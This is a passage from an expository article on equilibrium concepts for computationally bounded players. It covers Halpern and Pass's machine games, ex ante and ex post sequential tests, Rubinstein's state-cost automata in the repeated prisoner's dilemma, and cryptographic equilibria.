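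Halpern and Pass set the limit at 0.9n states. They argue that a machine within this limit that always answered correctly would give a description of x shorter than n bits, which is impossible. But a machine's description can take more bits than the machine has states, because each instruction has to name the next state, and naming one of s states takes about log s bits. Petersen's proof in *Busy Beaver Scores and Alphabet Size* (2017) shows that a machine with s states takes on the order of s log s bits to describe, and that s states can store about that many bits. When n is large, a machine with far fewer than 0.9n states can therefore hold all of x.

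Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, put this into practice. They needed a machine to write a program of 38,864 bits on its tape, which takes 38,864 states if each state writes one bit. Instead, they stored 11 bits in each state by choosing which other state it pointed to. This took 3,534 states to store the program and 127 to decode it, for a total of 3,661. The method works for any string of that length, compressible or not. Halpern and Pass's limit for such a string would be about 35,000 states, which leaves ample room to add the instructions for looking up one position.

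When the limit is 0.9n states and n is large, some machine of complexity 2 answers correctly every time and earns 10, so giving up is no longer a Nash equilibrium. That machine passes both tests because no machine can earn more than 10.

The example works if we measure size by description length instead. *The Aldous–Lyons Conjecture II* (2025) defines this as the number of bits in a fixed encoding of the machine, and compares it to the length of a Python program. Let a machine other than G have complexity 2 if its description is at most 0.9n bits long, and 3 otherwise. We also need an encoding in which a machine can store k bits with a description not much longer than k bits.

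Suppose some machine within the new limit answered correctly at every position. We could then describe x by describing this machine and adding "run it on every input in order and write down the answers". The addition takes only a few bits, mainly to specify n, so for large n the description would be shorter than n bits. But x has no description that short, so every machine of complexity 2 gives at least one wrong answer, and its expected payoff is negative. Machines of complexity 3 lose on every input. G, which earns 0, is therefore the best machine before play and the only Nash equilibrium.

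Suppose G has read a 0 and is in state b0. The position must be in the first half of x, so a replacement needs to store only n/2 bits and the instructions for looking one of them up. When n is large, the combined machine takes well under 0.9n bits, so its complexity is 2. It answers correctly at every position in the first half and earns 10, while G earns 0. The player at b0 therefore wants to switch, so G is not an interim sequential equilibrium. Every interim sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and G is the only Nash equilibrium, so the game has no interim sequential equilibrium.

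Before play, the same change would be very harmful. If the first bit is 1, the combined machine still gives up, but now with complexity 2, so it incurs the large loss. With a loss of 10n, its expected payoff is 5 − 5n. In the formula above, p is 1/2, g is 10, a is 0 and b is 10n.

G is an ex ante sequential equilibrium. Every other machine has a complexity of at least 2 on every input, so no change at b0 or b1 is a local variant. As in the two-input game, that leaves only the comparison at the start state, where G is the best machine.

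In the two-input game, the player wants to switch only when the input is 0, but here the player wants to switch whatever the first bit is. This is because at b1 a machine that stores the second half of x is just as attractive. The player can foresee this before play but cannot plan for it, because a machine that made both switches would have to contain all of x, which would make it too large to earn anything.

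## Checking whether the two tests must agree

In the two-input game, the lower-cost machine M0 passes the ex ante test and fails the ex post test. We can often tell whether this could happen in another game without running both tests at every state. Halpern and Pass prove several results, listed in the table, that depend only on how costs work, which states the machines use and which machines are available. A machine is lean if play reaches all of its states with positive probability.

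| What to check | What follows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Every interim sequential equilibrium is an ex ante one, and every ex ante one is a Nash equilibrium |
| All costs are local | Every ex ante sequential equilibrium is also an interim one |
| The machines in a Nash equilibrium are all lean | It is an ex ante sequential equilibrium |
| Every unused state costs its owner something | Every Nash equilibrium is lean |
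| There are finitely many machines, and a Nash equilibrium exists | Some ex ante sequential equilibrium has the same outcomes |
| Unused states never help, no player cares how complex the others' machines are, and a Nash equilibrium exists | Some ex ante sequential equilibrium has the same outcomes |

### From the ex post test to Nash equilibrium

The first row follows from the definitions, as we saw when setting up the tests. The step to Nash equilibrium relies on the start state, where the player can revise everything. A player in an ordinary game may have no such point. Take the clerk who forgets by the afternoon which kind of file she sent for stamping. Suppose she plans to close routine files, send on difficult ones and stamp blue. This is worth 3/4 · 3 + 1/4 · 8 = 4.25, less than the 5.5 she would get by sending on both kinds and stamping red. But no change at a single information set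 helps her:

- On a routine morning, sending the file on for a blue stamp would earn 2 instead of 3.
- On a difficult morning, closing the file would earn 3 instead of 8.
- At the stamping points, which only difficult files reach, a red stamp would earn 4 instead of 8.

Halpern and Pass show that the problem disappears if each player has an information set that comes before all of that player's others. If the clerk had such an information set before the file arrived, she could change both her morning action and the stamp there, and the plan worth 4.25 would fail at that point.

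### When costs are local

If the complexity function is local, a switch at a state q does not change the complexity on other branches. Every switch is then a local variant, so the two tests check the same switches and must give the same result.

Local costs guarantee that the two tests agree, but the tests can also agree without them. In the two-input game, M1's cost is global, and the tests disagree only when that cost is between 0.5 and 1.

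The result also depends on the assumption that the player reconsiders on the first visit to a state. Halpern and Pass contrast this with a model in which, at each step of the computation, a person comes in with small probability, sees the machine's state and decides whether to switch. With beliefs suited to that model, a game can have local costs and a Nash equilibrium but no interim sequential equilibrium.

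### Can a player acquire new states during play?

Halpern and Pass compare states to hardware, assuming that a player cannot acquire new states in the middle of a game. This assumption makes a charge for states local. In the two-input game, the player at q1 then cannot acquire q3 and so cannot switch to M1, which means M0 also passes the ex post test.

The restriction is plausible if the player must obtain all memory before play, as with a sealed device. If the player can buy more memory during play, the restriction is wrong, but we may not need it. A player who can wait for a 0 before buying q3, which neither M0 nor M1 can do, has only a local cost, and waiting is then better by both tests.

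We can't use the restriction to decide whether the player at q1 would be better off with a larger machine, because it assumes the answer. On input 0, M1 earns more than M0 whether or not the player can still change machines, and M0 passes only because the modeller has removed M1. The same restriction would let the machine that gives up pass the ex post test in the incompressible-string game.

The restriction must not apply at the start state, where the player is still choosing the hardware. Otherwise a player with M1 could not compare it with the smaller M0, and M1 would pass both tests even though it is worth less than M0 before play.

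Even if the number of states stays fixed, a change made for one branch can alter play on others. Suppose the clerk's machine uses a state r only for routine files. Once a difficult file is on her desk, she could rewrite r to help with it without mishandling any routine file. But a machine that had those instructions from the start would mishandle routine files. So the two tests can disagree even when the number of states, and the penalty for them, stays the same.

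The preprint by Halpern and Pass avoids this clash by letting the player rewrite a state only if the machine never enters it on a branch that doesn't pass through q. The published version drops this rule. The modeller can still prevent the clash by giving the replacement new states, but the hardware argument forbids them. That argument is therefore safest when the machine already has enough states that it uses only on branches through q.

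### Machines that use all their states

A Nash equilibrium in which every machine is lean always passes the ex ante test. Suppose a local variant gained d at a state that play reaches with positive probability p. Since the variant doesn't change what happens on the other branches, it would gain pd before play, as in the standard case, so the profile would not be a Nash equilibrium.

This argument does not extend to the ex post test, which also allows switches that raise costs on other branches. For example, M0 in the two-input game is lean and a Nash equilibrium but fails the ex post test at q1.

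If a machine isn't lean, Nash equilibrium doesn't restrict what it does in states it never reaches. Halpern and Pass give a one-player example in which all machines are free. The possible inputs are 0 and 1, but 0 has probability 1. The player earns 1 for printing the input and 0 for printing anything else. A machine M reads the input, moves to state b0 if it is 0 and to b1 if it is 1, and prints 0 in both cases. M is a Nash equilibrium because it earns 1, the highest possible payoff. At b1, however, the input would be 1, so printing 1 would be better. Because every machine is free, a machine that makes this change is a local variant of M, and Halpern and Pass conclude that M fails the ex ante test.

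This conclusion requires the player at b1 to believe that the input is 1, which conflicts with their own rule for beliefs. Under that rule, machines make occasional errors but the probabilities of the inputs stay the same. The input is certain to be 0, so M can reach b1 only through an error, and it should then print 0. The example can be repaired by having M print nothing at b1, which earns 0 on either input. Whatever the player believes, either printing 0 or printing 1 would then do better.

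Now suppose each state reduces a machine's payoff by 0.1. M has four states (the start state, b0, b1 and the halting state), so it earns 0.6. A machine that prints 0 without reading the input needs only two states and earns 0.8. M is therefore no longer a Nash equilibrium, and the better machine has no state b1 at which it could make a mistake.

Halpern and Pass say that a game has positive state cost if removing a state that a machine does not enter on a given view (other than the start state) lowers the machine's complexity on that view, and if a player's utility falls as the complexity of their own machine rises. If a machine in a Nash equilibrium of such a game had a state that play never reached, its owner could remove that state and get the same output with lower complexity, and so higher utility. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game is therefore lean and passes the ex ante test.

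However, the smaller machine has to be available. Suppose the player can choose only between the original M, which prints 0 at b1, and a version that prints nothing there. Both have four states and earn 0.6, so the second version is a Nash equilibrium. It still fails the ex ante test, because under Halpern and Pass's rule the player at b1 believes that the input is 0 and would rather print 0.

A cost for every state is also a global cost, so the results for local costs and for positive state cost apply together only if the number of states is fixed once play begins. In that case, every Nash equilibrium passes both tests, provided that switches do not affect the other branches. Halpern and Pass use both conditions when they apply machine games to players who forget, so the hardware argument matters there too.

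In the preprint, Halpern and Pass give a biological reason why unused states might be costly. They imagine DNA as a program and suppose that a larger program needs more energy, so evolution keeps the smaller of two programs that do the same thing. They infer that people at a conscious decision point would not want to change their program, and suggest that this could reconcile determinism with the feeling of free will. They leave this out of the published version. Their theorem is not strong enough to support the inference, because it covers only changes that leave costs on other branches the same. A person at a decision point might still want a larger program, as the player at q1 wants M1.

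### When an equilibrium exists

Some Nash equilibria that fail the ex ante test need only a repair in states that play never reaches. Halpern and Pass prove that this always works if there are finitely many machines. Their procedure keeps the beliefs fixed and goes as follows:

1. Find a state where some local variant does better. Play must reach this state with probability zero, by the argument used for lean machines.
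2. If there are several such states, start with one that does not come after another.
3. Switch to the local variant that does best there. This does not change the player's payoff before play.
4. Repeat until no such state is left. Later repairs do not undo earlier ones, so the process ends.

The third step assumes that there is a best variant, which is always true if the set of machines is finite. With infinitely many machines there might be none, for example if printing a longer string at that state always earned a little more.

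Their other existence result allows infinitely many machines. It requires non-negative state cost, which means that adding an unused state never makes a player better off. Free computation meets this requirement. If we remove every unused state from the machines in a Nash equilibrium, the outputs stay the same and no player's own costs rise. The result is a lean Nash equilibrium, which passes the ex ante test. Here too, the smaller machines must be available to the players.

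Each player must also be indifferent to the complexity of the other players' machines. Suppose Bob gets a bonus of 1 if his machine has fewer states than Alice's. Hers has four states, one of them unused, and his has three. Bob already gets the bonus, so he has no reason to switch to a two-state machine that earns 0.5 less before the bonus. If Alice removes her unused state, he loses the bonus. He can then gain 0.5 overall by switching to the two-state machine and regaining the bonus, so the players are no longer in equilibrium.

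Both results start from a Nash equilibrium. They therefore don't apply to rock-paper-scissors when randomizing lowers a player's payoff, because that game has no Nash equilibrium. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass prove that a Nash equilibrium exists when computation doesn't affect payoffs, provided that there are finitely many types, the machines' outputs have limited length, and the probabilities and payoffs are computable. In some games, every equilibrium uses irrational probabilities, but Halpern and Pass show that at least one equilibrium has probabilities that a machine can compute to any accuracy. The machine can play these probabilities by tossing a coin until the results determine which action to take.

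A Nash equilibrium is also guaranteed to exist if players can randomize without penalty over a finite set of deterministic machines. But including all the mixtures makes the set of machines infinite, so the repair procedure for finite sets does not cover this case.

Neither existence result guarantees an interim sequential equilibrium when costs are global, and the two-input game has none.

### A player who never reads the message

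So far, each machine has responded only to its own input, so repairing one player's machine at an unreached state has not affected the payoffs available to the other players' machines. In a game with several visible moves, an opponent who deviates can bring play to the repaired state, as the entrant does once the incumbent plans to accommodate. The two existence proofs do not apply unchanged to such games, although Halpern and Pass write that their results carry over with essentially no change.

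Another difficulty is that a player can avoid being tested off the path by not finding out what the opponent did. In Halpern and Pass's example, Alice chooses c or d. If she chooses d, the game ends and both players get 1. If she chooses c, Bob chooses between c, which gives both players 3, and d, which gives both 0. Alice choosing d and Bob planning d is a Nash equilibrium, but only because of an empty threat, since Bob would choose c if Alice did.

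To turn this into a machine game, Halpern and Pass add a mediator, a machine that passes messages between the players. Alice's machine sends her move to the mediator, which passes it on to Bob's machine, and Bob's machine sends back his move. Since machines print strings of bits, the modeller must decide which strings stand for which moves. Halpern and Pass let the string 0 mean c and every other string, including the empty string, mean d.

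Suppose that players lose nothing for using any machine, and that both use a machine D, which prints 1 without reading anything. D has only a start state and a halting state. At the start, Bob expects Alice to choose d, so he gets 1 whichever machine he uses. Alice gets 1 from d and would get 0 from c. Neither wants to switch, so the pair passes both tests.

Bob could instead use a machine that reads the message and chooses d regardless. The outcome would be the same, but this machine would have a state for the news that Alice had chosen c. In that state, if Bob believed the message, he would want to switch to c and get 3 instead of 0. D has no such state, so neither test covers what Bob should do after Alice chooses c.

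Reducing a player's payoff for each state in their machine does not remove the equilibrium in which Alice chooses d. Each player now prefers to replace D with a one-state machine that halts at once, since it prints the empty string, which also means d. The pair of one-state machines again passes both tests. There is also an equilibrium in which both players choose c, using two-state machines that print 0, as long as each state reduces the payoff by less than 2.

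With a different code, the same charge per state has the opposite effect. Suppose the string 0 means d and every other string, including the empty one, means c. The machine with the fewest states now chooses c. If Alice were certain to choose d, Bob's move would not matter, so he would use that machine. Alice would then do better to choose c and get 3. If there is any chance that she will choose c, Bob has even more reason to choose c. So both players choose c in the only equilibrium, although the game tree is the same as before. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that the outcome depends on how the modeller translates the game, and they leave open which translation is right.

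Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2015), in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, give conditions for a game between machines to represent a given game tree. In their example, one player seals a choice in an envelope and the other guesses it. The machines use a coded message instead of the envelope. No fast program can read it, but a player with unlimited time could break the code. The machine game is a sequence of games with longer and longer codes. To represent the tree, each of these games must have the same players moving in the same order, with the same payoffs at matching end points. Every strategy in the tree must have a machine that produces almost the same outcomes. If one player switches from such a machine to another fast program, the results must be indistinguishable, to any fast program, from those of some deviation in the tree.

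When these conditions hold, every Nash or sequential equilibrium of the tree has a counterpart among the machines, ignoring gains that become negligible as the codes get longer. The equilibrium in which Alice and Bob both choose c would therefore have a counterpart, but the machines could also have extra equilibria. Under these conditions, payoffs depend only on how play ends, so nothing can be deducted for each state a machine has.

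## Testing threats that cost something to keep

A player whose threat works never has to carry it out, so if keeping the threat ready costs something, the player has a reason to drop it. Rubinstein studied this problem in a 1986 model. Two players play the prisoner's dilemma infinitely many times, each through a machine whose action depends only on its current state. In each round, both get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1.

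Each player cares first about the long-run average payoff per round. If two machines have the same average, the player prefers the one with fewer states. This ranking represents a penalty per state per round that is too small to outweigh any difference in average payoff but enough to break ties.

### Tit for tat and grim as machines

Tit for tat and the grim strategy each need two states. Tit for tat copies the opponent's last move. The grim strategy cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects forever.

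| Machine | State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Friendly | Punishing |
| Tit for tat | Punishing | Defect | Friendly | Punishing |
| Grim | Friendly (start) | Cooperate | Friendly | Punishing |
| Grim | Punishing | Defect | Punishing | Punishing |

If players did not care how many states their strategies used, both playing tit for tat would be a Nash equilibrium, and so would both playing grim. Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates gets 2 each round. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 3 and −1 in turn, an average of 1, and one who always defects gets 3 once and 0 after that.

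With the fee, neither the tit for tat pair nor the grim pair is an equilibrium. When both players use tit for tat, they cooperate in every round, so neither machine enters its punishing state. Alice can switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates and still earn 2 on average. The same change works if both use grim. But only the unused punishing state kept Bob from defecting, so once Alice removes it, he does best to defect in every round and get 3.

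### A machine that punishes first

The punishing state would be worth its fee if the machine had to pass through it. In Rubinstein's example, the machine starts in the punishing state, where it defects, and moves to the friendly state only after the opponent has defected too. In the friendly state it cooperates, and it returns to the punishing state if the opponent defects. Two such machines defect in round 1 and cooperate from round 2 onwards, so each player averages 2.

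No other machine earns more than 2 against this one. A player who defects against the friendly state gets 3, but then needs a round of mutual defection, worth 0, to restore cooperation, for an average of 1.5 over the two rounds. A player who uses one fewer state also loses payoff. A machine that always cooperates never gets the opponent out of the punishing state and earns −1 in every round. A machine that always defects alternates between 0 and 3, which also averages 1.5. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

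It would remain one even with a fee of 0.1 per state per period. The two-state machine would then be worth 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the machine that always defects would be worth 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. Their values become equal only when the fee reaches 0.5.

We can now apply the ex post test at the start of round 2. Both machines are in the friendly state, and a one-state machine that always cooperates will earn 2 from here on. Alice no longer needs the punishing state to get past Bob's opening punishment, so she drops it. Bob does the same, and neither can then deter the other from defecting.

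Rubinstein makes this test part of his solution, semi-perfect equilibrium. M(q) denotes the machine M started in state q. If the players use machines M₁ and M₂, play takes them to some states q₁ and q₂ by round t. The pair is a semi-perfect equilibrium if, for every t, no machine does better against M₂(q₂) than M₁(q₁) does, and the same holds for player 2. "Better" means a higher average payoff, or the same average with fewer states.

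The test applies only at rounds that play reaches when both players use the given machines. Rubinstein says it is in the spirit of subgame perfection, the requirement that strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onwards. But the test does not show whether a player would punish an unexpected defection, because none occurs in equilibrium.

In a semi-perfect equilibrium, the machines use every state infinitely often, because a player would drop any state once it was no longer going to be used. Threats are still possible, but they must rely on states that the machine uses anyway. Rubinstein compares this to how social institutions, organisations and human abilities decay without regular use.

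### How much cooperation survives

In a semi-perfect equilibrium of this game, either both players average 0, or their averages are both positive and add up to 2. In the second case the averages have the form

α(3, −1) + (1 − α)(−1, 3),

where α is a fraction between 1/4 and 3/4. The players get there by taking turns to defect alone, with α the share of rounds in which player 1 does so. The best equal division gives each of them 1. Mutual cooperation, which would give each of them 2, is excluded.

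The equal division shows how a machine can keep a threat without a separate state for it. Each machine has a paying state, in which it cooperates, and a collecting state, in which it defects. The machine leaves the paying state after one round whatever happens, but leaves the collecting state only after the opponent has cooperated. Alice starts by collecting and Bob by paying, so each alternates between 3 and −1, for an average of 1. If Bob refuses to pay, Alice's machine stays in its collecting state, which now punishes him, and he gets 0 each round until he pays. A one-state machine would do worse against this one, since always cooperating averages 0.5 and always defecting averages 0.

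No semi-perfect equilibrium gives the players (2, 2). Because the machines are finite, the pair of states must eventually repeat, and from then on play follows a fixed cycle. Both players can average 2 only if they cooperate in every round of the cycle. In a semi-perfect equilibrium, the machines have only states used in the cycle, so every state of both machines cooperates. Either player could then get 3 in every round by always defecting.

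To rule out everything else off the segment, Rubinstein needs a longer argument:

1. **No machine uses the same state twice in one cycle.** Suppose Alice's machine did. Bob could then make play repeat only the stretch between the two visits, or leave that stretch out. If the stretch had an average different from that of the whole cycle, one of these changes would raise his payoff. If the averages were equal, he could repeat a shorter loop with fewer states.
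2. **The players change actions at the same time.** Suppose Alice changes her action from one round to the next and Bob does not. Bob is using two states to play the same action twice, only to keep count. He could use one state for both rounds and let Alice's change tell him when to move on.
3. **The cycle therefore contains only two kinds of round.** Either the players always match, so that both cooperate or both defect, or exactly one of them defects in every round.
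4. **A matching cycle cannot include mutual cooperation.** Suppose it does, and Alice defects in one such round. Bob's machine jumps to another state in the cycle, and Alice can carry on from there. Since she got 3 instead of 2, the jump must hurt her, so the stretch it skips must pay her more than the average. That stretch therefore includes a round of mutual cooperation. Apply the same reasoning to the last such round in the stretch, and so on. The cycle is finite, so these above-average stretches eventually join up into whole trips round it. But a whole trip pays exactly the average, which is a contradiction.

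The only matching cycle left is constant mutual defection, which gives (0, 0). Cycles in which exactly one player defects give the points on the segment.

### Why the player now wants a simpler machine

In the two-input example, reaching a later point made the player want a costlier machine, but in Rubinstein's game it makes the player want a simpler one. With two inputs, the ex post test omits the cost that the extra state would have imposed on the other input but counts the state's benefit, which is still to come. In Rubinstein's game, the test omits the round in which the punishing state was useful but counts the cost of that state, which is still to come.

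Whether a player wants a simpler machine also depends on when the model charges for states. Halpern and Pass charge for the whole combined machine, including states it has already left. Under their rule, Alice would save nothing in round 2, because a machine that punishes once and then always cooperates still has two states. Rubinstein's model stops charging players for a state when they drop it. If it instead charged them in full for all their states before play, Alice would have no reason to discard the punishing state, and the pair would survive the test.

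If Alice can drop a state in round 2, she might have planned to do so from the start. Holding two states for one round and one state thereafter would earn the same average as her original machine, with lower fees from round 2 onwards. That plan would therefore be better before play as well, and the pair would also fail the ex ante test. But no machine in the model can drop states. Rubinstein notes that the option to replace a machine appears only in the solution concept and is not a move in the game. The tests give different results here because only one of them includes that option.

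### What the ex ante test allows on its own

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988) studied the same kind of game using Nash equilibrium alone in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. They found that in symmetric games with two actions per player, all equilibrium payoffs lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table, and that payoffs on the main diagonal are always attainable. In the prisoner's dilemma, Nash equilibrium therefore allows every equal division from (0, 0) to (2, 2), in addition to the divisions that Rubinstein's stricter test allows. So full cooperation is an equilibrium if players judge their machines only before play, but not if they judge them again in every round.

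Hernández and Solan (2014) set out the argument in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*. Against a machine with m states, a player needs at most m states, because a best reply can fix one action for each state of the opponent's machine. Equilibrium machines must therefore be the same size. The rest of the argument resembles Rubinstein's proof. Neither machine repeats a state before it has used them all, and the players change actions together.

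The equilibria that support full cooperation begin with a long phase of mutual defection, as in the machine that punishes first. Each round of this phase has its own state, and a later deviation sends the machine back to the start of the phase. Neither player can omit these states, because the opponent's machine starts cooperating only if both players complete the phase. Hernández and Solan suggest that players could understand the phase as "a signal of strength". Under Rubinstein's test, both players would discard these states as soon as the phase was over.

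If states cost nothing, players can achieve any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each more than 0, a result known as the folk theorem. Any fee, however small, removes every pair off the two diagonals. Rubinstein and Abreu call this a "striking discontinuity".

### Deviations, random machines and larger fees

The discontinuity arises only when strategies are not tested after a deviation. In *The Strength of a Little Perfection*, Kalai and Neme (1992) introduced a measure of how far a strategy pair meets the requirement of subgame perfection, and showed that the discontinuity disappears when the pair meets it to any positive degree. Such a requirement helps sustain threats because if a machine must also respond well after the opponent defects, a state for that purpose is no longer redundant, even if the opponent never defects.

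Kalai and Neme also showed that tit for tat fails such a test, even in part. Suppose both players use it and Bob defects once by mistake. From the next round on, they take turns defecting while the other cooperates, starting with Alice, and each averages 1. If Alice ignored the mistake and cooperated, both would go back to earning 2, so she would not want to carry out the punishment that tit for tat prescribes.

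The problem arises for any strategy that reacts only to the opponent's moves. When Bob defects by mistake, the only input to his machine is that Alice cooperated, so it cannot prepare for her response to his defection. Kalai and Neme conclude that studying perfection requires machines whose next state can depend on both players' moves.

The folk theorem also holds again when players can randomize and weigh complexity against payoff. Hernández and Solan subtract c from a player's average payoff for each state in the player's machine, then let c go to zero. If players use only deterministic machines, this gives the same payoffs as Rubinstein and Abreu's ranking. If players may choose a machine at random, every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than the punishment payoff becomes attainable in the limit. The total deduction for states also goes to zero.

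In one of their examples, with Rubinstein's payoffs in place of theirs, the players aim for average payoffs of 1/6 and 13/6 by repeating a six-round cycle, with one round of mutual defection, two of mutual cooperation and three in which only player 2 defects. Play begins with a long punishment, followed by a "babbling" phase of alternating blocks of cooperation and defection. Each machine saves states by reusing some from the babbling phase in the six-round cycle.

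A reused state has to accept either action from the opponent, so the opponent can defect there without being punished. Each player therefore chooses at random which states to reuse. An opponent who wants to exploit them has to search for them, and each wrong guess starts the long punishment again. A machine that can get through these punishments and continue the search needs far more states. A player would build that machine if states were free, but with a fee per state, the added fees exceed the gain from the search.

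The fee has to fall in a narrow range. If k is the length of a babbling block, the punishment lasts k³ rounds, and Hernández and Solan prove that the example works when

12/k⁴ < c < η/(4k³),

where η is below 1/6, the smaller of the two target averages. Such a c exists only if k is above 288, which gives each machine about 25 million states. Their proof shows that such equilibria exist, but it doesn't offer a likely account of how people cooperate. These are also ex ante equilibria. The opening punishment happens only once, so a player applying Rubinstein's test would drop its k³ states afterwards.

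Oprea's results on redundant states, described earlier, are some evidence that players don't remove such states from their machines so carefully. Rubinstein calls his measure of complexity naive and notes that it ignores how complicated the transitions between states are.

### A limit instead of a fee

A modeller can instead cap the number of states without penalizing players for the states they use within the cap. Players then have no reason to drop an unused threat. In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat against itself is again a Nash equilibrium if the cap is two or more states, and neither player wants to switch machines at any later round on the path of play.

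Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* surveys games with such caps. These caps can also produce cooperation when the number of rounds is finite, where unlimited players always defect. Suppose two players use grim for 100 rounds. The only profitable deviation is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last. Grim cooperates throughout those 99 rounds, so the deviating machine receives the same signal each time and must count the rounds with its own states, which takes 100 states. No player can do this with a cap anywhere from 2 to 99. Defecting earlier gains 1 in that round and loses at least 2 later, so both players keep to grim.

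Unequal caps can affect how severe a punishment is. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Ordinarily, neither player can hold the other's average below 0. But a large enough machine can identify a small one's pattern and beat it in every round from some point on.

Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, shows that a moderate advantage in size is not enough. If the larger machine's size is a polynomial function of the smaller one's, such as its square, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round as both machines grow. Neyman shows that an exponential advantage is enough. When n is large, a machine needs somewhat more than 2ⁿ states against an opponent with n states. An advantage in size makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because the worst punishment is simply to defect.

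### Threats between players who cannot break a code

Cryptographers usually limit a machine's running time instead of its number of states. They allow only machines that run in time at most polynomial in the length of the code, and assume that no such machine can break the code except with a tiny probability. This makes the ex post test hard to apply, for much the same reason as in the bet on primes.

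*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) illustrates the difficulty with a guessing game. Alice picks a string x and sends Bob f(x), where f is a one-way permutation. This means f is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and no two strings give the same result. Bob wins 1 from Alice if he names x and loses 1 to her otherwise. He always wins if computation is unlimited, but when it is limited, both players choosing at random is an equilibrium when judged before play. Bob almost always loses in that equilibrium.

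For any message Bob receives, however, there is a quick machine that prints the right answer. The random guess therefore fails an ex post test that compares it with every permitted machine. Gradwohl and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask which play is best at a single point, given the computational limit, because the limit restricts how a machine performs across many messages. They assume that players choose their machines before the game and cannot change them.

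They still want to exclude empty threats, but averaging over the messages that Alice normally sends does not always do this. They change the game so that both players get 2 if both send the string 0 and both lose 2 if only one does, with the other payoffs unchanged. If both choose at random among the other strings, Alice gets almost 1. If she sent 0 instead, Bob would want to reply with 0, which gives him 2 instead of −2, and Alice would also get 2. Only Bob's plan never to answer with 0 keeps her from sending it. A test that averages over Alice's usual messages does not detect this empty threat, because 0 is not one of those messages.

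Gradwohl and colleagues' solution is the threat-free Nash equilibrium. It allows a player to respond badly at some points, so long as this doesn't deter the other player from a move that would otherwise pay. To check for threats, they work backwards from the end of the game:

1. Take a point where a player moves, and consider a different move there.
2. Suppose that neither player faces an empty threat in what follows.
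3. Compare the player's payoff with what the planned move would give under the same condition.
4. If the different move gives more, the player faces an empty threat.

In the original guessing game, Bob's inability to find x benefits Alice, so it does not threaten her and the random strategies pass the test. They fail in the modified game because Alice faces an empty threat there, as the entrant does in the entry game.

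Gradwohl and colleagues ignore gains up to a small amount ε to allow for codes that a lucky guess might break. They therefore have to look for threats across a whole round, because many small threats at different points could together be worth more than ε. They also limit players, for each code length and each ε, to machines that break the code with probability at most ε. A machine that stores the answers to all codes of length 100 is excluded at that length but allowed at lengths where those answers no longer help.

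Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) define a stricter condition in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*. In a computational subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching to another polynomial-time machine, whatever has happened so far and whatever the machines have in memory. They include every memory state because a deviating player might also have rewritten the machine's memory.

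Their equilibrium is for a repeated game with three or more players. The players follow an agreed sequence of actions until one deviates. The others then use their moves to exchange encrypted messages and agree on a secret random seed, which lets them coordinate a punishment that the deviator cannot predict. After a fixed number of rounds, everyone returns to the agreed sequence, even if someone failed to punish.

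The punishment has a fixed length, which limits how long two problems can last. Punishing may hurt the punishers, who would then rather not do it, and the deviator may do better with a machine that happens to contain the secret key. Suppose the exchange and punishment take 20 rounds, and each round counts for 0.9999 as much as the one before. Those 20 rounds then make up at most 0.002 of the total weight. If payoffs range from −1 to 3, no change of behaviour during them can gain more than 0.008.

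The threat is therefore credible only in the sense that abandoning it gains less than ε, even though carrying it out may not be the best choice. A single deviation from the agreed sequence may also gain less than ε. The punishment is there to stop a player from profiting by deviating repeatedly.

For games that represent a finite tree, Halpern and colleagues define a computational sequential equilibrium. They judge a change in strategy by its average effect over all the histories the player cannot tell apart. In the envelope game, some machine guesses the hidden choice correctly for any one coded message, but a player who cannot break the code would use that machine after every message that looks similar, and on average it does no better than a random guess. Unlike Gradwohl and colleagues' test, this one can handle more than two players and choices that other players do not see. The theorem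 that such an equilibrium exists assumes that the tree has perfect recall.

### Which gains are too small to matter

These solutions differ in where they look for a better machine and in how much of a gain they ignore.

| Solution | Where it tests | Gains it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-perfect equilibrium | Every round on the path | None, since saving one state is enough |
| Computational threat-free Nash equilibrium | Before play, and every round for empty threats | Negligible ones |
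| Computational subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium | Every history and memory state | Anything up to ε, which may be as large as 1/n for a game of size n |
| Computational sequential equilibrium | Every group of histories the player cannot tell apart | Negligible ones, with a bound that may depend on the deviation |

A gain is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other such fraction as the code length k grows. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible and 1/k² is not. At k = 100, 2⁻ᵏ is less than 10⁻³⁰ and 1/k² is 0.0001.

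Halpern and colleagues explain why a definition that counted every gain, however small, would be of little use for computationally limited players. For any polynomial-time machine, there may be another that spends slightly longer trying to break the code and does slightly better, so there may be no best reply. They let the negligible bound on gains depend on the deviation, because the codes may have to be longer before a more powerful machine becomes harmless.

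The choice of bound can decide whether a protocol counts as stable. Gradwohl and colleagues discuss protocols in which two players gradually reveal their parts of a secret. A player who stops early has a slightly better chance of knowing the secret than the other player, and this advantage shrinks only polynomially with the number of rounds. Such a protocol is nearly free of threats, but it doesn't meet their definition because the advantage isn't negligible.

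Rubinstein's players, by contrast, act on a saving that is smaller than any gain in average payoff, so they drop any threat they never use. If they ignored all gains below some fixed ε, including savings on fees, a small enough fee would give them no reason to change, and both using tit for tat would again be stable. Rubinstein cites a similar earlier result by Roy Radner, who showed that players who accept almost-best replies can come close to (2, 2) in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

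## Testing a player who forgets: which changes are possible

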